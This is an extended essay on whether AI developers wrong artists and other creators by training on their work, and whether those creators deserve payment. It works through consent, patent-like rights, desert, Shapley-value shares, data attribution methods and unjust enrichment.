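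Shoemaker's answer on free-riding depends on the difference between copyrights and patents. British and American lawyers usually justify both as ways of encouraging useful work. A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention. Patents are hard to get because the invention has to be new, useful and not obvious, and only about 56% of American applications filed between 1996 and 2005 succeeded. Copyright comes automatically with any original drawing, so its protection is narrower and mainly forbids copying. If Davidson could demand payment for every profitable use of his pictures, he would have the power of a patent without meeting its requirements. Other illustrators could demand the same from him, and he would probably pay more to the big owners of films and comics than he collected.

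Shoemaker denies that a model copies the works it learned from. He imagines someone who walks through the Louvre's sculptures, writes down their heights, materials, curves and shadows, and how these go together, then sells the journal to a young sculptor. The journal isn't a copy of any statue. The comparison fails where a model can reproduce a picture almost whole, and ordinary copyright clearly applies there. The developer also has to copy the files to train on them. Shoemaker replies that nobody sees those copies, so they don't replace the original or make the artist appear to say something they didn't.

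That last point matters for Davidson's loss of control. In a tradition Shoemaker traces to Immanuel Kant, publishing an author's book without permission forces the author to speak. Training doesn't present anything to an audience, and a new picture in Davidson's style isn't Davidson's speech unless somebody passes it off as his. If imitating a style were wrong in itself, human imitators would be doing wrong too.

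The law could reasonably forbid training machines on artists' work while leaving human artists free to learn from it, just as it can treat a trawler differently from a fishing rod because the trawler can empty the sea. Shoemaker calls such a rule ad hoc, since the only reason he can find for it is to protect artists' incomes. But he comes close to making the same point as the trawler example when he compares human artists to native plants, which grow in soil made by earlier plants and add to it, and AI images to an invasive species that grows in the same soil and threatens to crowd everything else out.

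Still, limits on trawling protect the stock of fish without making it the property of the people who used to catch them. In the same way, a rule against large-scale training might be good policy even if developers took nothing from Ana. Shoemaker would rather see artists campaign for far more public arts funding, which would help Ben as much as Ana.

### McIntyre's two rights

In "The Right to Restrict AI Training" (2026), James McIntyre tries to find a right that human learners don't violate. Bozenhard (2026) summarises the paper's two arguments and then criticises them in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*.

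In the first argument, McIntyre supposes that creators do have something like a patent on their work, so others need permission for much more than copying. People may still learn from the work without permission, because their right to freedom of thought outweighs the creator's right. But an AI model has no moral status and therefore no right to freedom of thought, so nothing outweighs the creator's right when a company wants to train one.

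Someone may still owe something to a person whose right they justifiably override. In an example from moral philosophy, a hiker breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. Her need outweighs the owner's right, but she should still pay for the window she broke. If Ana's freedom of thought only outweighs the rights of the illustrators she learned from, perhaps she owes each of them something as well. McIntyre could say that freedom of thought cancels their rights completely, but then the patent-like right almost never applies between people, and it is unclear why it should apply when a machine is involved.

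The people who build and use models have freedom of thought, even if the models don't. In *Does AI have a right to free speech?*, McCarthy-Jones (2023) notes that AI can support human thinking. In *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, Perault (2026) insists that people shouldn't lose their freedom to learn just because they learn with AI. He was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. His argument is a stretch when applied to a commercial developer. A company that runs a billion images through a data centre is making a product, and its engineers' freedom of thought doesn't change that. The argument is much stronger for a scholar who trains a small model on recent novels to see how their prose has changed.

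McIntyre abandons the argument for another reason. He doubts that authorship gives anyone so wide a right. Shoemaker's comparison helps explain the doubt, since a novelist would get that much control over other people just by writing a novel, while an inventor has to satisfy an examiner first.

McIntyre's second argument is that the owner of a website may bar the crawlers that collect training data while admitting people with ordinary browsers, just as a gallery may ban photography and still let visitors look, sketch and remember. The owner controls only which tools people may use there, so the argument gives no reason to stop art students from learning from the work.

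A gallery's rules stop applying when a visitor leaves, and they don't cover a developer that buys a printed book and scans it. Publishers have tried to prevent this use by printing notices in their books. Since 2024 Penguin Random House has printed one forbidding anyone to use its books for AI training, and according to *Don't train your model on my novel*, a sizeable minority of recent books carry similar statements, which probably have no legal force. Perault recalls an older case in which an American publisher printed a notice in its books forbidding resale below a dollar, and the Supreme Court sided with the resellers.

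Bozenhard objects that McIntyre's argument gives the right to the wrong person. McIntyre admits that artists often don't own the sites that show their work, but says they can sometimes negotiate protection from the owners. Bozenhard replies that a few famous artists might. Most depend on galleries for buyers and reputation, and on large platforms for an audience, so they accept the terms they are offered. The platform may also be the developer. Meta trains on public posts and photos going back to 2007, and in many countries its users have no practical way to refuse. If Ana put her drawings on Instagram in 2010, McIntyre's argument lets Meta keep other companies' crawlers away from them but gives her no claim against Meta.

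This objection seems decisive as far as contributors are concerned. Even Perault, who wants fewer restrictions on training, says that platforms shouldn't make the choice for their users. He cites a case in which a court refused to let X, formerly Twitter, enforce its terms of use against Bright Data, a company that collects web data, partly because X didn't own the posts.

### Can anyone answer for what a model learns?

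Bozenhard proposes that the important difference between human learning and machine training is that people can hold a human artist responsible for what she does with earlier work. He calls this inspirational responsibility. It can be aesthetic, as when critics praise James Joyce for what *Ulysses* does with the *Odyssey* or fault a piece of fan fiction for adding nothing. It can also be moral, as when people blame a plagiarist or ask whether an artist gave due credit. It even covers reading, since we might ask a man to justify the time he spends with a book of misogynistic jokes. A model can't deserve blame or give reasons. Bozenhard thinks that artistic life depends on this responsibility, and that without it concern for originality, credit and trust between artists would wear away. On this view, we have a reason to restrict machine training but not human learning.

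However, models don't choose the drawings they learn from. People at the developer decide what to collect and whether to ask permission, and they can answer for those decisions. Bozenhard sees this and replies, in brackets, that responsibility might then be spread so widely that there is too much of it. Even then, someone is responsible, and sometimes it is fairly easy to say who. *Why training AI can't be IP theft* quotes filings in a lawsuit against Meta which allege that its AI team won approval to use a library of pirated books after the question went up to Mark Zuckerberg. The hobbyist who fine-tuned a model on Hollie Mengert's pictures chose them deliberately and could be asked why. On Bozenhard's test, the hobbyist looks like any other person using an artist's work, though a rather inconsiderate one.

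It is also unclear why training should be wrong because a machine can't be held responsible for what it does. A search engine can't be held responsible either, and it too extracts patterns from pages other people wrote. If only responsible beings were allowed to extract patterns from a work, search engines could not operate. We normally ask whether the person using a tool behaved well.

That suggests a better use for Bozenhard's idea, as a standard for developers. A company that draws on other people's work, like a painter who does, should credit them where possible and give weight to their interests. By this standard, much of the training so far looks bad. But the standard rules out only careless training, and a developer could meet it by asking permission first. Bozenhard leaves open what property right, if any, might follow from inspirational responsibility.

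Existing law offers little support for the standard. France and Germany, among other countries, recognise moral rights, which protect an author's name and the integrity of her work separately from her income. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of legislation, court decisions and official guidance, found none that applies these rights to training data. The legal scholar Catanzaro argues that moral rights should become the focus of copyright law, since machine output can replace human art in the market but can't express anybody's experience. Credit might not satisfy everyone, though. *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) reports that creative workers value credit in general but have more mixed preferences about credit for training a model.

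### What does posting a picture agree to?

Developers' defenders often say that authors accepted the use of their work in training when they published it. The technology blogger John Gruber thought it fair to include public web data by default and let owners opt out. The designer Louie Mantia (2024), in *Training AI*, answered that being free to access doesn't make a work free to use. He added that people constantly post work they don't own, and that someone who reposts his pictures has no right to decide for him how they are used.

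The writer Ian Bogost, who found his own books in Books3, a collection of pirated books that Meta had used for training, takes a more generous view. Techdirt's *Publishing a Book Means No Longer Having Control Over How Others Feel* (2023) quotes him saying that a pleasure of authorship is that others will use one's work in unpredictable ways. He treats permission as separate from whether Meta infringed anyone's copyright, which he leaves to the courts.

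Bogost is right about readers, but an author can welcome unpredictable readers without agreeing to every use. A novelist can't predict which director will want to film her book, but the director still needs a licence. When she publishes, she loses some practical control, such as the power to keep the story secret or stop people discussing it, but she keeps the rights that the law reserves to her. So publishing the book doesn't settle whether she has a right to control machine training. If she has that right, she kept it when she published, and if she doesn't, the developer doesn't need her agreement.

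It matters more on Goetze's account, where the wrong is breaking a shared understanding. The date of posting counts there, for the reason Kreuder gave about people who uploaded work before they knew what training was. The law may already be shaping a new understanding. In the European Union, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains, rightsholders can opt their online work out of commercial data mining by machine-readable means, including a website's terms and conditions. An illustrator who knows this rule and posts without opting out has less reason to be surprised than Ana did, though she may have no say in the terms of the site she uses.

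People who release work under a free licence have a weaker complaint than Ana's, because they gave the public permission in advance. Molly White, who writes the newsletter Citation Needed, finds it understandable that they are dismayed when a huge company trains on their work. She compares them to a photographer who discovers that someone has sold a freely licensed wildlife picture as a crypto token. Some free licences require credit, though, and a contributor who used one could fairly complain of not getting it.

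Books3 is a simpler case, since the authors hadn't put those books on the web and nobody paid for the copies. Even *Why training AI can't be IP theft*, which defends training on anything a company can lawfully view, regards training on pirated copies as plainly illegal. The developer did take something here, a copy of each book, but it would have wronged the author in the same way if its staff had downloaded the file just to read it, so that wrong doesn't show that authors own what a model learns.

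### Refusing and being paid

Goetze, McIntyre and Bozenhard all mainly look for a reason to restrict training. If any of their arguments succeeds, Ana or the owner of her website gets a right to refuse training. That is different from payment, which many contributors want.

Copyright has usually connected the two. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* goes back to the first copyright act, of 1710, under which an author who controlled the copying of her book could license it to a publisher and live on the money. This works when the buyer wants that particular book, but an AI developer doesn't need any particular illustrator and can do without Ana if she refuses. Onward, a British think tank that opposes strict licensing rules, argues in *Permission to Learn* that such rules would earn rightsholders little, partly because any single work has little value. That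 looks correct for an ordinary illustrator, but the argument is weaker for a newspaper with a large archive, or for Mengert, whose pictures were the whole reason for the fine-tuned model. A right to refuse would matter most to someone like Chloe, who has kept her clients and might not want to be involved.

People can also have a right to payment without a right to refuse. *Dream machine* (2026) reports that creators demanded that printers ask permission but that broadcasters pay a fee. Levies and compulsory licences for AI would likewise require payment but not permission, as Pasquale and colleagues note in distinguishing them from their own proposal for a new right over training. Such a payment wouldn't answer Goetze's complaint about consent, because developers would still have taken the work without asking.

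It is too late for contributors to refuse the use of their work in models that already exist, so the most they could get is some remedy for the company's failure to ask. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* finds no generally applicable binding remedy for training that developers finished before the new rules on licensing and opting out took effect. Even if there were one, it isn't obvious how much money would be due. Ana might be owed a few cents if the measure is the fee she could have negotiated, and nothing if it is the income she lost because of the copying, since she would have lost that income anyway.

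Ana might object that her drawings, together with everyone else's, were worth a fortune to the developer. *The AI Copyright Trap* (2025) calls the reasoning behind this the "if value, then (property) right" fallacy. A thing's maker doesn't have a right to control its use just because someone profits from that use. But Ana may still deserve a share of the profit because she helped make it possible, even if she owns nothing the model learned.

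## Do contributors deserve a share of what the system earns?

People often deserve things they have no legal right to. A nurse who sits up all night with a frightened patient may deserve a bonus that her contract doesn't mention. Ana can similarly argue that the image system would be useless without the work of illustrators, and that people who help make something valuable should share in what it earns.

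The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave claims like this their standard form. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* explains, a person deserves something because of some fact about that person, called the basis. A student deserves a high grade, for instance, because she did excellent work. Desert differs from entitlement, which depends on existing rules. Suppose a man leaves his fortune to a rich grandchild who treated him badly, and nothing to a poor one who was kind to him. The rich grandchild is entitled to the money, but the poor one may deserve some of it. Ana is in the poor grandchild's position, so a court ruling that training is lawful wouldn't refute her claim.

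Feinberg's three parts don't include who should provide what is deserved. The McDonald's slogan "You deserve a break today" left that out, and so does "Artists deserve better." Ana needs a basis that gives the developer in particular a reason to pay her.

### Effort, burdens and contribution

Most modern writers on deserved income follow Locke, who thought people deserve what their toil produces. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice*, most of them base what people deserve on effort, compensation for the costs of the work, or contribution to what society produces.

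Effort doesn't distinguish Ana from Ben, who spent just as many years learning to draw, and it has other problems as a basis for desert. In *Justice and the Meritocratic State*, Mulligan (2018) describes a community garden member who tirelessly weeds an unplanted plot, and doesn't think this earns him extra vegetables. Mulligan also notes that people often work hard now so that later tasks will take less effort. If effort alone counted, Ana would deserve less for a drawing that takes her an hour than a beginner would for a worse one that takes a week.

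Compensation for burdens suits people who did something extra to supply data, such as a performer who stands for hours in a scanner. It doesn't suit Ana, because she drew the pictures for her clients and the crawler took none of her time when it copied them. Her burden is the lost income, and Ben has lost the same amount.

Contribution does distinguish Ana from Ben, because her drawings helped to train the system and his didn't. It also gives Chloe, who lost no clients, as good a claim as Ana's.

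Ana didn't mean to contribute to the system, which might weaken her claim to deserve a share. The encyclopedia describes someone who accidentally catches a criminal and so may be entitled to the reward without deserving it. But Ana deliberately made good pictures for people to look at, and the developer used them because they were that kind of picture. Feinberg thought a researcher who perfects a serum may deserve gratitude, and presumably she may deserve it even from patients she never had in mind. Lack of intent is a stronger objection to a claim by someone whose mouse movements trained an office agent.

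Gratitude might also be all that Ana deserves. Feinberg held that people most basically deserve attitudes, such as approval or thanks, and that prizes and payments are ways of expressing them. A developer could express thanks by crediting contributors, though a credit alone would seem too little from a company that earns billions.

Some arguments for paying contributors aren't based on desert, which depends on what someone has already done. If the payment is meant to keep people producing new work to train on, it is an incentive, and the best person to pay might be Ben, if he is about to start a new series of drawings.

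### Does anyone deserve their talents?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls wrote that nobody deserves their native talents or the social position they start from. He doubted that people deserve even the character that lets them work hard, since it depends largely on a fortunate upbringing. Many readers have taken this as an argument against desert in general. On this reading, if Ana doesn't deserve her steady hand or the parents who bought her paints, she can't deserve anything that rests on them.

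The philosopher George Sher replied that a person needn't deserve the basis of her desert. Otherwise she would also have to deserve the basis of that basis, and so on without end. Teachers don't ask whether a student deserved her intelligence before they give her an A. Sher thought it sufficient that some bases, like effort, are spread evenly enough for less gifted people to achieve things too. This seems right. Even if it weren't, Rawls's doubt would count equally against the developer's engineers, who didn't deserve their talent for mathematics. *Rawls against desert*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, adds that Rawls's remark was about choosing a scheme of cooperation for a whole society. The remark therefore doesn't settle whether one company should pay the people whose work it used.

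Luck may weaken Ana's claim in another way. Ben draws as well as she does, and his pictures would have been just as useful, but no crawler found them. Mulligan thinks that people deserve income for contributions that reflect their merit. In his example, Mary and Rachel are equally good lemonade sellers, and they deserve the same income even if Mary sells more because of luck. If he is right, Ana deserves no more than Ben.

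*Contribution, Reciprocity, and Justice* takes the opposite view, that contribution can justify unequal rewards even when it results from luck, because people should return the benefits they receive. This is closer to Ana's complaint, since the developer benefited from her work and not from Ben's. That explains both why she has a claim and why the developer should meet it. Someone who accepts only Mulligan's account should think that desert gives Ana no special claim.

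### Dividing $100

Even if reciprocity gives a contributor a claim to a share, we still have to work out how much she contributed. Imagine that a developer and two illustrators, Ana and Chloe, together earn $100 from an image system. They would earn nothing without the developer and nothing without drawings, but either illustrator's drawings would be enough.

Ana's marginal contribution is the amount by which the total would fall if she alone dropped out. The developer would still have Chloe's drawings and would still earn $100, so Ana's marginal contribution is zero, and so is Chloe's for the same reason. But if they both dropped out, the total would fall from $100 to nothing, so it would be odd to say that neither had contributed anything. Marginal contributions can also add up to more than the total. If the system needed both sets of drawings, losing Ana, Chloe or the developer would eliminate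 the whole $100, and paying each of them their marginal contribution would take $300.

In 1953 the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a better rule. Participants join one at a time, and each person's share is the amount the total rises when they arrive, averaged over every possible order.

| Order of joining | Whose arrival raises the total from $0 to $100 |
|---|---|
| Developer, Ana, Chloe | Ana |
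| Developer, Chloe, Ana | Chloe |
| Ana, developer, Chloe | Developer |
| Ana, Chloe, developer | Developer |
| Chloe, developer, Ana | Developer |
| Chloe, Ana, developer | Developer |

Ana and Chloe each bring in the money in one of the six orders, so each has a Shapley value of $16.70. The developer brings it in in the other four and gets $66.70. The rule distributes the whole total, pays the same to participants whose contributions are identical and pays nothing to anyone who never adds anything. Mulligan notes that no other rule does all of this while also meeting one further technical condition.

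If there are n illustrators and any one of them is still enough, an illustrator brings in the money only when the developer joins first, which happens in 1 out of n + 1 cases. The illustrators therefore get 1/(n + 1) of the total between them, and each gets 1/(n(n + 1)). If every illustrator is indispensable instead, the money comes in only when the last participant joins. Everyone is equally likely to be last, so each participant gets 1/(n + 1). If the illustrators join together as a union, the union and the developer need each other, so each gets half.

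| | Two illustrators | 100 illustrators |
|---|---|---|
| Any one illustrator is enough | $16.70 each, $33.30 together | 1 cent each, 99 cents together |
| The illustrators act as one party | $25 each, $50 together | 50 cents each, $50 together |
| Every illustrator is indispensable | $33.30 each, $66.70 together | 99 cents each, $99 together |

With 100 illustrators, their combined share ranges from less than a dollar to almost everything, depending on how easily one can replace another and whether they count as a group. Real image systems probably fall in between, because they need a great many drawings but no particular ones. If the system needs any 40 of the 100, by the same reasoning the illustrators are together due 40/101 of the total, or about $39.60, though each one's marginal contribution is still zero. If ten million illustrators supplied drawings to a system that needed 40% of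 them and earned $1 billion, they would together be due about $400 million, or $40 each.

A contributor's share also depends on the developer's alternatives. Suppose the developer in the original example could have earned $70 using only out-of-copyright paintings. Then only the other $30 depends on the illustrators, and Ana's share falls from $16.70 to $5.

### Which contributors could a developer replace?

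Liang and Lu (2026), in *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI*, offer a way to think about which contributors are replaceable. They propose that an AI output should count as infringing a work only if the system couldn't have generated it without that work. They represent each existing work as a point in space, and in the simplest version, a system trained on those works can produce anything that lies between the points. Removing a point from the middle doesn't change what the system can produce, because the points around it still cover the same region, but removing one from the edge makes some outputs impossible.

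As the collection grows, the importance of any single work depends on how often people make something very unusual. If such works are extremely rare, nearly every possible output eventually stops depending on any single work. If they are more common, some works may remain essential however large the collection becomes. Liang and Lu wrote about copyright, but their result also applies to pay. An illustrator who draws in a popular commercial style is easy to replace with other artists in the collection, while a cartoonist whose pictures resemble nobody else's may not be. Hollie Mengert was in an even stronger position, because the hobbyist's fine-tuned model depended on her pictures in particular. If she and the hobbyist were the only participants, she would be due half of anything the model earned, but the artists whose work trained the original Stable Diffusion would also have some claim.

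However, being hard to replace isn't the same as being deserving. If a second developer, just as good as the first, joins the original example, the four participants get $25 each, so Ana's share rises by half without her drawing anything new. If a thousand more illustrators post similar work, her share almost disappears. Feinberg said that the basis of desert must be a fact about the person who deserves, but these changes depend on facts about other people. Mulligan similarly argues that Katy Perry earns so much more than slightly less talented singers because she has no close substitutes, and that this part of her income is undeserved. He could say the same about the developer's $66.70, most of which comes from being the only developer in the example. Shapley values reasonably describe how much each participant mattered given who else was there, but they reflect scarcity as well as merit.

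### Estimating the value of data in real models

To calculate Ana's marginal contribution exactly, a developer would have to retrain the whole system without her drawings, and would have to do the same for every other contributor. Shapley values would take even more computation, because they require a model for every combination of contributors. That means 16 models for four artists and more than a billion for thirty.

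Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, tested a way to divide royalties among four artists. They trained an image model on a large collection of paintings without any by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso or Rembrandt, then fine-tuned it on different combinations of the four artists' work. They measured how likely each version was to produce a given picture, and converted the results into Shapley values and then into royalty shares. An artist's share was highest when the picture resembled his work, and when a prompt asked for a blend of styles, those artists shared the credit. In a similar test with text, medical papers earned most of the credit for a medical abstract. European Parliament proceedings made the abstract less likely, so the royalty rule would count their contribution as zero.

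The results are sensible, but the method doesn't determine how much money the copyright owners should share, which matters a good deal to contributors. It only divides a given pot among them. Wang and colleagues think it reasonable for developers to keep a fraction of the revenue, since training is expensive, but the formula doesn't give the fraction. When they generated pictures unrelated to any of the four artists, the shares came out nearly equal. They take this as a sign that the method favours nobody unfairly. But if the pot stayed the same size, the four artists would be splitting royalties for a picture they had contributed almost nothing to.

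They expect the method to work best with a handful of owners who each hold a lot of material. Two training runs on the same data produce slightly different models, so the measured share of a very small source would be tiny and partly random. The method therefore can't produce a meaningful figure for an illustrator with 500 images among a billion.

For large models, researchers mostly use shortcuts. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) sorts them into families, including methods that follow a model through its training and methods that retrain it on random portions of the data. The best-known shortcut is the influence function, which estimates from the finished model how an output would change if one training example were removed. Roughly, an example gets a high score if training on it would adjust the model's numbers in ways similar to the adjustments that would make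 the output more likely.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether these scores find the right examples. They separated out the training examples that contained a particular property, such as a point of grammar or a fact like Warsaw being the capital of Poland. To check that these examples had taught the model the property, they trained one model on everything and another without them. They then tested whether three kinds of influence function picked out these examples. The examples with high scores were relevant on average, but often didn't contain the property, and the results varied with the method and the kind of property. A payment scheme based on these scores could easily pay the wrong author.

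Their largest training set had 5.6 billion tokens, and Claude Opus 5's was more than 1,700 times as large. The method also has problems that a bigger experiment wouldn't fix. Influence functions assume training has reached an ideal stopping point, but developers rarely train that long. They can also miss the combined effect of a group of examples, just as marginal contribution does with Ana and Chloe. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which an ordinary keyword search was better than an influence method at finding the passages that support a fact. In other work they cite, such passages appeared among the 500 highest-scoring documents only 30% to 55% of the time. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes similar findings that the estimates can correspond only weakly to the results of actually removing or reweighting the data.

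Paying people by their measured influence on a system would make these problems worse. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026), a study of AI music, expects that the choice of attribution technology will increasingly shape who gets paid. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim. Wang and colleagues assume honest owners, but acknowledge that an owner might pad a collection with AI-generated images to get a larger share. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) argues that payment by measured influence fails to give people an incentive to behave honestly. Even accurate scores might not give artists what they hope for. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2019) simulated such payments in *Mapping the Potential and Pitfalls of "Data Dividends"*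 and found that they could be severely concentrated among a few people.

### What would the text have cost?

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) avoid the problem of tracing influence by estimating what a developer would have to pay people to write the training text from scratch. They assume a writer produces 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earns $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. This comes to about a fifth of a cent per word, or $150 for a 70,000-word novel. They chose these figures to underestimate the cost. Their method values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its fifteenth edition cost about $32 million to produce, excluding printing.

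In a study of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, paying people to write the training text would have cost at least ten times as much as training the model in every case, and 300 times as much for GPT-4. For three of the ten organisations whose revenue was compared with these costs, the text would have cost more than the organisation earned in a year. At the same rates, and counting three words to every four tokens, the text behind Claude Opus 5 would cost at least $16 billion if people wrote all of it.

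Kandpal and Raffel's estimate is strong evidence that developers depend on an enormous amount of unpaid work, but weaker evidence about what they owe. It counts words without adjusting for quality, so a forum thread is worth as much per word as a textbook. A developer that had to commission its text would also buy much less of it. The estimate measures how much labour went into the text, while the system's earnings depend on what that labour added. People wrote most of this text for other reasons and would have written it even if nobody had built a language model.

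The estimate and the Shapley values are compatible because all the world's writing can be worth more than the computers that process it, even if any one page is worth almost nothing to a developer who has so many others. Contributors therefore have a good case that they deserve something as a group, but most have a very poor case for a large individual payment. Kandpal and Raffel suggest that developers could pay a royalty on revenue instead of a lump sum. Small companies could afford this more easily, and contributors would earn more if a model became very profitable.

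### "They have already been paid"

Clients paid Ana for most of the pictures in her portfolio. A carpenter who sells a table to a restaurant doesn't get a share of the restaurant's profits, and it may seem that Ana shouldn't get a share of the developer's either.

But unlike the restaurant, which bought the table, the developer bought nothing from Ana. Her clients paid for the work she did for them, and fees set in 2010 did not account for image generators. The objection works better for people who were paid to produce training data. An expert who writes examples for a medical model knows what they are for and has presumably decided that the fee is worth it. Salaried staff may be in a similar position. In *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, every creative worker in the sample wanted compensation if a company trained AI on their work. For employees, the job itself could count as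 compensation, but freelancers and former employees wanted extra pay.

Kandpal and Raffel raise an objection to their own view. A software engineer reads a blog post about the programming language Rust, uses what she learned to speed up her company's products, and gets a promotion. It would be unreasonable to say that she owes the blogger money, even though the blogger contributed to her success. Contribution alone therefore doesn't always create a debt.

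Perhaps the difference is that programmers write these posts for one another. The engineer repays the blogger, in a way, by answering someone else's question next month, and nobody expects more than thanks. A developer that charges for a model trained on the same posts isn't taking part in that exchange. One that gives its model away has a better answer, although Ana can still lose clients to a free model. This reply depends on what contributors expected, so it has the same weakness as Goetze's argument about consent.

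### Quality and effort

Contributors might object to being paid by any of these measures. An influence score shows how much an example affected a model. It doesn't show whether an author spent ten years on a book or copied it, or which of two sites with the same drawing belongs to the artist. Miller (1998), in *Desert and merit*, asks how we can know what people deserve when we can't observe what goes on in their minds.

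Contribution is easier to judge than effort, since it doesn't depend on what went on in anyone's head. Teachers grade essays and publishers pay for manuscripts without knowing how hard the writer worked. Wages are also a poor measure of merit, since lazy and hardworking colleagues can earn the same salary, but most people don't conclude that employers should stop paying wages. So an imperfect measure of contribution could be good enough to divide money between a newspaper and a film studio. It wouldn't be good enough for individual illustrators, whose shares would be tiny and close to random.

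### Developers and chip makers

The developer's engineers designed the system, investors risked their money on it, and chip makers supplied the chips. If a chip maker joins the original example as a fourth participant, and the system can't earn anything without it, the developer and the chip maker get $41.70 each, and each illustrator's share falls from $16.70 to $8.30. Every additional indispensable partner reduces the illustrators' shares further. The illustrators Ana learned from also contributed, which is one reason to think of AI's gains as a shared inheritance.

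This is a good reply to anyone who says that the profits belong to the artists, but it doesn't show that the artists' share is zero. The developer has already paid the chip maker, the engineers and the electricity company the prices they named. If the $100 is what remains after those payments, it makes no sense to count them again, and Ana and Chloe are the only suppliers who haven't been paid.

The developer could answer that Ana's price would have been only a few cents, so what she deserves is a weak basis for claiming a large sum. She may do better to ask instead whether the developer should be allowed to keep what it gained by using her work without paying.

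## Are AI developers unjustly enriched by other people's work?

Suppose a bank clerk mistypes an account number and sends $1,000 meant for a plumber to a stranger called Frank. Frank stole nothing and broke no promise, but he still has to give the money back. Lawyers call this unjust enrichment, and Ana's complaint that a developer gained from her drawings without paying her sounds a lot like it.

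A claim of unjust enrichment requires that the defendant received a benefit, that the benefit came at the claimant's expense, and that the defendant has no adequate ground for keeping it. If the plumber had given Frank the $1,000 as a wedding present, Frank would have benefited at the plumber's expense, but the gift would be an adequate ground for keeping the money.

A successful claimant gets restitution, meaning the defendant hands over a gain, whereas damages compensate for the claimant's loss. In Frank's case both come to $1,000. But suppose he borrows a neighbour's van without asking while she is on holiday, earns $300 moving furniture, and returns the van undamaged with a full tank. She has lost nothing, so damages would give her little or nothing. Restitution could give her $80, the price of hiring a van, or the whole $300.

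The moral idea behind the law of unjust enrichment is that people shouldn't keep what they got from somebody else unless there is a good reason for them to have it. The claimant needn't deserve anything. Frank has to repay the bank even if it is a bad one. The claim also doesn't require anyone to have behaved badly, which is attractive in a dispute where one side calls training theft and the other calls it learning.

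### Applying the test to training

In *Unjust enrichment as a remedy for AI's unauthorised use of protected data*, the legal scholars Li and Lee (2026) apply the three elements to AI developers and add a fourth question, whether the developer has a defence.

Showing that developers benefited is the easy part of an unjust enrichment claim. They avoided paying licence fees and got better models. Li and Lee attribute some of the improvement between two successive versions of the image generator DALL-E to fuller training data, including pictures that people made.

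It is harder to show that developers gain at creators' expense. Li and Lee count as losses the licence fees that creators could have earned, the customers they lost to the system, and harm to privacy and reputation, as when Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from social media for a face-recognition system. Ana did lose customers, but so did Ben, and she would have lost hers even if the developer had left out her drawings. The missing licence fee is a loss only if the developer needed a licence, which the two sides dispute.

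On a looser reading, a benefit comes at someone's expense if it comes from them, as Frank's use of the van came from his neighbour. Ana then passes the test and Ben fails it, so she would have a special claim. But a café that gets more customers when a theatre opens across the road also gets a benefit from someone else, and the theatre has no claim to it. The obvious difference is that the neighbour owns the van, but the theatre doesn't own the people walking past. If that is the explanation, Ana again has to show that she owns what the model learned.

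Perhaps the third element can separate the cases. Li and Lee list three factors that make a gain unjust:

- Mistake, as when someone accepts a platform's terms without realising that they allow training.
- Failure of consideration, where the deal behind a benefit turns out to be invalid.
- Lack of consent, which is Ana's complaint.

Even so, the developer might have a defence in a free licence or in fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Li and Lee accept that a finding of fair use could defeat an unjust enrichment claim along with a copyright claim, which makes unjust enrichment less independent of copyright than it first appears. Judges have disagreed about whether training is fair use. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports a ruling that training on copyrighted books was fair use but building a library of pirated ones wasn't, while TechSpot's *A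 court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports a ruling that training by Ross, a legal research company, wasn't fair use.

### The doctor and the security cameras

In *Generative AI Training as Unjust Enrichment* (2025), Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan turn to unjust enrichment because they are dissatisfied with copyright. They argue that if training infringes copyright, authors can demand court orders and damages large enough to end the industry. If it is fair use, authors get nothing and may stop producing the new work that future models need. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan seek a middle ground by sorting enrichment into three kinds.

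Enrichment is wrongful when it comes from violating someone's rights. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case from 1889, a young man poisoned his grandfather to get his inheritance, and the court didn't let him keep it. Courts can take all of a wrongdoer's gains, even when they exceed the victim's loss, so that people don't profit from wrongdoing.

Enrichment is rightful when the recipient paid for the benefit or someone gave it away. If a homeowner installs security cameras, burglars may avoid the whole street. Her neighbours owe her nothing, because she knew they would benefit and went ahead without asking them for money. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan say that she waived payment.

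The remaining kind is unjust enrichment in the strict sense. Bob faints in the street, and Dr Alice, a passer-by, treats him. Bob did nothing wrong, but he hasn't paid, and Alice didn't waive her fee by treating him in an emergency without first agreeing on one. Courts make Bob pay the normal price for the treatment, even if it fails.

Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan think that training is like Dr Alice's case. They distinguish training from collecting the files beforehand and generating pictures afterwards. They argue that training isn't wrongful, because adjusting a model's numbers neither copies nor distributes a work. But it isn't rightful either, because developers didn't pay and creators didn't waive payment. As Kreuder argued about consent, nobody could waive a fee for a use that hadn't been invented, and authors would be unlikely to give away the means of putting themselves out of business.

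The developer would then owe whatever the parties would have agreed on if they could have bargained. That would give creators a right to payment but not a right to refuse. When a court sets the price, this is what the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed called a liability rule. Liability rules suit cases where bargaining is impractical, and a developer can hardly negotiate with millions of people. But this argument doesn't extend to fine-tuning on one person's work, because a company that wants to imitate Hollie Mengert can negotiate with her directly.

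The doctor example also helps limit the number of people a developer must pay. A passer-by with no medical training who helps Bob can't send him a bill, since people who help out of kindness don't expect a fee. Gordon-Tapiero and Kaplan infer that people who blog for fun have probably waived payment, but professionals like Ana haven't.

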